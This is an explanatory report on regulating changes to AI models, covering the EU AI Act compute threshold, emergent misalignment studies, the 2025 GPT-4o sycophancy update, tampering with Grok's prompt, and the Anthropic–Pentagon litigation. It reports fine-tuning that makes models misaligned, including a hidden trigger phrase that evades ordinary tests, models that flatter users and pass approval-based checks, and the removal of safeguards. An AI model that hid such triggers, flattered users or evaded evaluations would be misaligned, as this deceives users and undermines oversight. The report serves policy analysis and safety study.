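The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model poses it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

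The Commission treats a modification as an indication of significant change if it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold depends on how the original model is classed. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24). For other models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22), because the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

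Engineers commonly estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training process does about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

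- The original training used 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 80 novels, uses 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

The fine-tuning uses one 500,000th of the threshold. The number of parameters is the same in both estimates, so it cancels out and only the token counts matter. A company that trains the whole model further would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

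If the developer had kept its training data secret and nobody could estimate the total, the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, provided the model wasn't classed as having systemic risk. That would lower the threshold by a factor of 63, and the company would reach it after about 80 billion tokens.

A company that does become a provider has to document only its own modification. It must also have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

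### What 6,000 examples of bad code can do

Experiments since 2025 have shown that fine-tuning far below the threshold can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so.

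The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some expressed hostility to people, for example, or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

The researchers also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code and behaved normally. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model also behaved normally outside programming, so the harm came from the apparent deception and not from the code alone. An inspector who read only the assistant's side of the two insecure-code datasets could not have told which one was dangerous.

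In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o. But even if each of the 6,000 examples were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 6 million tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/800,000 of that model's threshold.

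Other groups have found the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in three families of models, including one model with half a billion parameters. The researchers also produced it with a single adapter of the smallest possible kind. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, like the one in the section on fixed chips, such an adapter holds 8,192 numbers.

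*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also reproduced the effect with wrong advice on several subjects, and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's normal behaviour. When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in 2026, they reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

All these experiments used deliberately bad data, so they are weak evidence about how often an ordinary company's fine-tuning goes wrong. The researchers also mostly measured models' written answers to questions, which may differ from what the models would do with real tools. But the results are strong evidence that the amount of computation is a poor way to tell harmless modifications from harmful ones, because training on insecure code takes as much computation as training on secure code.

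### Changes to openly released models

Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards a developer has trained into a model, such as its refusal to help with dangerous requests. This is hardest to control when the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies, and correcting the official version doesn't change the altered copies.

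Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that such changes can make rules on the original developers ineffective. As one remedy, they consider putting duties directly on the companies and individuals who modify models.

Under the Commission's guidelines, few of those people will have such duties. The developer of an openly released model is also exempt from some documentation requirements, but only if the model has no systemic risk and its licence lets anyone modify and redistribute it. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, whether or not they release it openly.

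The Commission's reasoning implies that such a developer should anticipate small modifications by others. It justifies putting duties on those who make large modifications by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee their effects on systemic risk. Before release, a developer could fine-tune its own model in harmful ways to see how easily the safeguards fail. After release, it has few good options. The Commission can order it to recall the model from the market, but a recall wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

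### Why the Commission chose a simple number

The Commission acknowledges that training computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It uses this measure because many companies have to work out whether they count as providers, and it wants a test that is simple to check. Computation is a single number that reflects the size of the model and the amount of training data. Companies can estimate it reasonably well, and the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

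The threshold is a fraction rather than a fixed amount so that the rule applies equally to large and small models. Training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would cover a modest change to a large model but not a drastic change to a small one. The Commission also expects a modification that crosses the threshold to involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright duties.

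These are good reasons for a rule about paperwork, since few companies would benefit from writing formal documentation every time they taught a chatbot their product names. The same reasons give weaker support to a rule about safety, because a company that makes a small but harmful change does not have to look for the harm.

The Commission has some room to act against such a company, since the one-third rule is only an indication and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more rigidly. It says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when their change uses more than a third of the original computation. A company that relied on this could reasonably object if the Commission later called it a provider for a much smaller change. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court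 of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The compute test also can't measure changes that involve no training. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sells a chatbot platform based on GPT-4, which it adapts with written instructions and access to customers' documents. The company concluded that it wasn't the provider of a new model, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. That conclusion seems right for an ordinary business assistant, but a company that used the same methods to build a chatbot for deceiving people would get the same result from the compute test.

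### Adding a check on consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule and adding a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk. They were responding to the Commission's April 2025 draft, but the final version kept the same threshold for companies that modify other developers' models.

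| Change to a general-purpose model | Commission's compute test | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Brief fine-tuning on hate speech | Not a provider | Provider |
| Connecting the model to an ordinary company archive | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Connecting it to a nuclear regulator's documents | Not a provider | Probably a provider |
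| A system prompt that tells the model to deceive users | Not a provider | Possibly a provider |
| Training with more than a third of the original computation | Provider | Provider, unless extensive evidence shows the risks are unchanged |

This test would catch the obvious cases that the Commission's rule misses, but it would do less well with surprising ones. Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the publication of *Emergent Misalignment* found its result highly unexpected. A company that in 2024 had scanned the consequences of training on insecure code would probably have listed only insecure software. Companies would therefore have to test the modified model on subjects outside the new data and compare its answers with the original's. Hacker and Holweg call for testing both models, but a small company may lack the skill to do this well.

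The choice of test could also affect who pays for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, covers software. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as a new manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act's test to decide this question as well. If courts agreed but adopted the Commission's compute rule, most companies that fine-tune models would escape liability as manufacturers, though victims could still sue them for negligence under national law.

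### What CERRE wants the Commission to clarify

CERRE's proposals mostly concern high-risk systems. CERRE asks the Commission's AI Office to publish criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, such as new functions that create risks or a significant effect on accuracy or bias. The guidance would cover changes to the model, its tools and instructions, its safeguards and human oversight, with examples of changes that are substantial and changes that aren't. CERRE also wants guidance on when an expanded purpose counts as a new one, on chains of systems like the hospital's, and on what a vendor and a customer must tell each other.

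It is also unclear how the Act applies to testing on the public. Developers often send some of their users to an updated version and compare its results with those of the current one. CERRE points out that this could count either as research, which the Act largely exempts, or as putting a modified system into use. Under the second interpretation, a high-risk system could need a new conformity assessment before the experiment starts.

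CERRE thinks routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, because companies might otherwise put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave the project support or input, would all benefit from such a rule. But CERRE also suggests a safeguard that would add work for companies, a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The FDA deals with the same problem by having makers compare each new version with the original device. Without such a check, a provider could change a system completely over ten updates and never have to reassess it.

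In June 2026 CERRE said the AI Office's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation, and no final version appears to have come out since. The Commission doesn't appear to have revised its guidelines on general-purpose models either. It has said it will review them as technology and the market change, and that it expects more companies to cross the one-third threshold as they use more computation for modifications.

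### A reason to leave old systems alone

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used for the listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

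A system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, which the Act's preamble equates with a substantial modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid major changes.

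The exemption gives vendors an incentive to leave serious faults alone. Suppose a vendor launches a hiring program in the autumn of 2027 and later finds that it underrates older applicants. The vendor can treat a small correction as maintenance. But if the program needs a redesign, the vendor would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, whereas it would remain exempt if it left the fault in place. Discrimination law still applies, and customers may insist on a compliant product, so vendors won't always leave such faults unfixed.

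It may also be hard to tell when the exemption has ended, because whether a change meets the definition of substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment.

### Why a developer's own training doesn't make a new model

The one-third rule applies only to companies that modify somebody else's model. When a developer trains its own model further, the Commission considers it the same model, however much computation the developer uses. The model's lifecycle begins with the large first training run and includes everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including changes after release.

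The Commission explains that developers build models in many connected steps. They may compress a model, merge the weights of several versions or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Hacker and Holweg describe how the Commission's draft had proposed the one-third threshold for developers too. The final text applies the threshold only to downstream companies, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

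Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the first large run may have accounted for 40% of the computation behind OpenAI's o1 model. That would be two-thirds as much as the first run (40 divided by 60). A separate company that did the same amount of further training on somebody else's model would be well over the threshold and would become a provider, whereas OpenAI would have continued to develop its own model.

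This exemption is only partial, because the developer already has a provider's duties, which continue for as long as the model exists. It must keep its documentation up to date and give companies that build on the model the information they need. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. If developers repeat their assessments after important changes, treating each version as a new model might add little except paperwork.

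The broad definition of a model matters more for models released before August 2025. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring these older models into compliance. The Commission says the later deadline covers them throughout their lives, so a developer could argue that a much-improved version is still the old model and has until then to comply.

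According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the guidelines only partly settle whether modifying an older model can end this treatment. Endal and colleagues ask how another company that substantially modifies an older model can meet its own duties now, when the original developer may not have to supply documentation until 2027.

A developer's update can also matter under the other test. If the vendor of the retailer's hiring program switches to the developer's latest version, the Commission may regard that version as the same general-purpose model as before, while the hiring program has undergone a substantial modification. The vendor then has to reassess its program because of a change another company made.

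## Changes developers make to models in use

Most people and companies that use a large language model never hold a copy of it. They send text over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the servers send back an answer. A developer who changes what runs on those servers changes the service for everyone, without users having to install or accept anything. The vendor of a hiring program built on a language model, for example, may not know that the developer has released an update.

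The developer can load new weights, edit the system prompt, or adjust the filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Users see the same name and text box after any of these changes.

Suppose a charity uses a hosted chatbot to answer questions about debt. On Friday the chatbot advises people to see a counsellor before borrowing more, and on Monday it encourages them to borrow. The charity can't tell which layer has changed. It can't even be sure that anything has changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

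### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honesty.) ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), so even occasional bad advice could reach many people.

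The problem came mostly from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A toy calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a user wants to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model writes a candid answer and a flattering one. The main signal gives the candid answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 5. The thumbs signal gives them 3 and 9. (All these figures are invented.)

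- If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0 and the flattering one 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8, so training favours candour.
- If each signal counts for half, the candid answer scores 5.5 and the flattering one 7.0, so training favours flattery.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The FDA asks medical device makers to assess planned changes together because changes that look beneficial alone can cause problems in combination.

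### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI put the combined model through its usual checks. Results from the automated tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the model.

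The warning came from staff whose job was to talk to the model before launch. Some said that it "felt" slightly off. None mentioned sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Because the model's metrics were good and the staff's concerns were vague, OpenAI launched it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

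The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped make the model flatter people. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test that measures approval. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

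OpenAI reversed the change within days. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, watched how people used the model over the weekend, and edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it still had the old weights and controlled every copy in use. Users could not make these changes themselves, and nobody could take back the advice the model had already given.

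Most users also had no way to know what had changed. OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had included too little detail in its release notes. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the updated model's system prompt, which he then compared with the prompt after the rollback. But comparing prompts can't reveal a change in the weights, where OpenAI found the main problem.

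OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The report it published with GPT-5 that August included results on sycophancy, so it kept at least some of these promises. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a tester's impression would now stop a launch.

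### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Developers can change a system prompt without retraining the model. In May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently changed one without permission. On 14 May, the company's chatbot, Grok, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people on the social network X who had asked about something else.

xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated "xAI's internal policies and core values", according to the statement that IT-Online reproduced. The company reversed the change. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it said that this process "was circumvented in this incident", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*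 (2025).

xAI didn't explain how this happened, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out that the company didn't say who was responsible either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employee defeated a good control or skipped a weak one. A weak control seems more likely, because this was at least the second such incident. In February Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change then as well. One employee could not have made the change alone if the servers, like the AI chips that count signatures before accepting a new rule, had refused any prompt without digital signatures from two people.

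Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. The company also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

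### How xAI's promises held up

Within days, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether this answer was connected to the 14 May change.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI had recently added an instruction to Grok's prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. The Decoder reported that the company reversed its prompt changes afterwards. xAI later apologised and blamed an update to the code around the bot, not the language model. According to the company, the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo the tone and views of the posts it was answering.

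xAI's promise to publish its prompts held up best. People outside the company could find the instruction about political incorrectness in the public files and see xAI remove it, which they could not have done in February. The promise of stricter review did little good, because it was meant to stop employees from making unauthorized changes, and nothing suggests that the July changes were unauthorized. The monitoring team looks weakest, because the bot posted such things publicly for sixteen hours when the team was supposed to be watching it day and night.

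Even if xAI fully kept its promise to publish, a file on GitHub would not prove that the servers use that file, and ordinary users of Grok get no attestation report that could prove it.

### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude in military use?

Nobody has shown that OpenAI or xAI meant to harm its customers, but a customer may also fear that its supplier will deliberately change a model in harmful ways. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of posing this risk.

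US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), these barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

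The department's technical case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the memo's main claims. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", meaning the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

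Anthropic answered with declarations from two of its executives:

- Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or its main contractor. Afterwards it can't reach the model, alter it or shut it down.
- The weights don't change by themselves. To upgrade, the department has to replace the whole model with a new one, and it does so only after it and its cloud providers have tested the new one.
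- Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has a filter that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the filter can't block anything.
- The limits on surveillance and weapons were terms in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

The department produced no evidence against any of this. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the department's lawyers had written that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that they feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train an unwanted behaviour into a future version before delivering it.

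Anthropic could not alter or disable the copies of its models already in military use. The evidence for this came from Anthropic itself, but the department runs those systems and would have been in a good position to contradict it.

The fear about future versions is more reasonable in principle. A supplier could try to hide a trigger phrase like the one in the emergent misalignment experiments. But so could any other company that sells AI models, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The department also decides when to install a new version, and it offered no evidence that its tests would fail to detect tampering.

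The department's position is unusually strong for a customer. A company that uses a model on the developer's own servers has no such protection, and the supplier does have the powers that Michael described. This can affect public agencies too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem, and the court's record contains no evidence that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously.

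### Two courts, two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each led to its own case.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue there, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. Lin held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is doing neither. She also found that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Among other evidence, she cited an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the department finalised the designation, saying that a deal was "very close".

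The D.C. Circuit court of appeals had refused in April to pause the other designation. It weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

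The D.C. Circuit's decision concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage and manipulation by "any person", not only by an adversary. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't change the model after delivery. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions. But it held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

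Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two courts disagree less than the results suggest, because neither relied on a finding that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The majority in Washington was concerned with refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. A soldier whose request Claude refused during an operation might care little that Anthropic had not intervened that day.

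Even so, the majority reads the law very broadly. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a secret refusal is far more dangerous to a customer than one the supplier has explained in advance. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

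The department may keep removing Claude from its own work, but Lin's order still blocks the designation under Section 3252 and the wider government ban. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's record suggests it will probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

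### What California and New York require

Contracts and lawsuits protect large customers better than ordinary users, who depend more on general laws. Two American states have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought the New York law close to the Californian text.

Both laws cover "frontier models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 this total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes, so an update can bring a model under the law. If the first training run took 9 × 10^25 operations and later training adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts. (The EU, by contrast, treats a developer's own further training as part of the same model, however much there is.)

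SB 53 requires a developer that releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, to publish a transparency report. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and to what extent outside evaluators took part.

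Neither law defines how much change is substantial. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer both writes and applies the test, much as a carmaker decides whether an update is minor. But the public can read the test, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide when a changed model needs a new one.

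Both 2025 incidents happened before these laws applied, and the laws would probably have made little difference to either. GPT-4o may have been too small to be covered, since outside estimates put its training below 10^26 operations. Even if it had been covered, and OpenAI had counted the April update as substantial, the report wouldn't have had to mention flattery. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gives thousands of people slightly worse advice about their lives falls outside that definition.

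The Grok incident would more clearly have fallen outside SB 53. The law requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days (New York allows 72 hours). California's list includes an unauthorised modification only if it changed the weights and caused a death or injury. At xAI somebody changed the prompt, and there were no reports of injuries.

| Change | Does it require a new report under SB 53? | Does a fixed version protect the customer? |
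|---|---|---|
| New frontier model under a new name | Yes | Yes, until the developer retires the old model |
| More training under the same name, like the GPT-4o update | Only if it meets the developer's own test | Yes, for customers who can choose one |
| Edited system prompt, like Grok's | Very unlikely | Only if the customer writes its own prompt |
| Stricter or looser filter | Very unlikely, though the developer must still follow its framework | Usually not |
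| Withdrawal of an old model | No | No |

The lawmakers had a reason to set a high threshold for requiring a full risk report. Developers may edit a prompt many times a month, and reporting on every edit would waste their time and make the important reports hard to find. But developers could, with little effort, publish a dated list of changes to the weights, prompt and filters, with a line or two on each. ChatGPT's users could have learned from such a list in April 2025 that they were talking to a different model.

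### Version numbers, change notes and fixed versions

Developers already do some of this voluntarily, mostly for paying businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic let companies that build on their models choose a fixed version, often with its release date in the name. They also offer names that always point to the newest version. A company that picks the fixed version can test the next one before switching, as the Defense Department does.

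The protection is incomplete, because a fixed version normally keeps only the weights the same. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that run Claude had made some of its answers worse over the previous weeks, although the models hadn't changed. Customers who had chosen a fixed version could still get the worse answers. A fixed version also keeps its old faults, and the customer has to switch to another when the developer stops running it.

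People who use a chatbot through an app have much less choice. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year without changing its name. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for everyone, and many users protested that they had lost a model they relied on or had grown attached to. In response, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

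Developers also differ in what they publish about changes. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, and Anthropic publishes dated copies of the main prompts in its Claude apps. OpenAI publishes release notes and has promised to include more in them. The researcher Renée DiResta wants companies to also disclose when they have adjusted a model by hand because of a news story, a regulator's question or an executive's decision. She suggested that xAI's openness might be "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. xAI has kept its prompts public so far, though neither state's law would stop it from taking them down.

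Customers who don't want to rely on release notes can test the model themselves. The debt charity could write 400 questions for which the right answer is to advise against borrowing, and ask the chatbot all of them every night. Suppose it normally gets 6% wrong, or 24. Random variation would usually produce between 15 and 33 wrong answers (24 ± 1.96 × √(400 × 0.06 × 0.94)). If it gets 48 wrong one night, something has almost certainly changed, even if the release notes don't mention it. The test detects only faults that the charity has thought to ask about, and even OpenAI's launch tests did not include one for flattery in April 2025.
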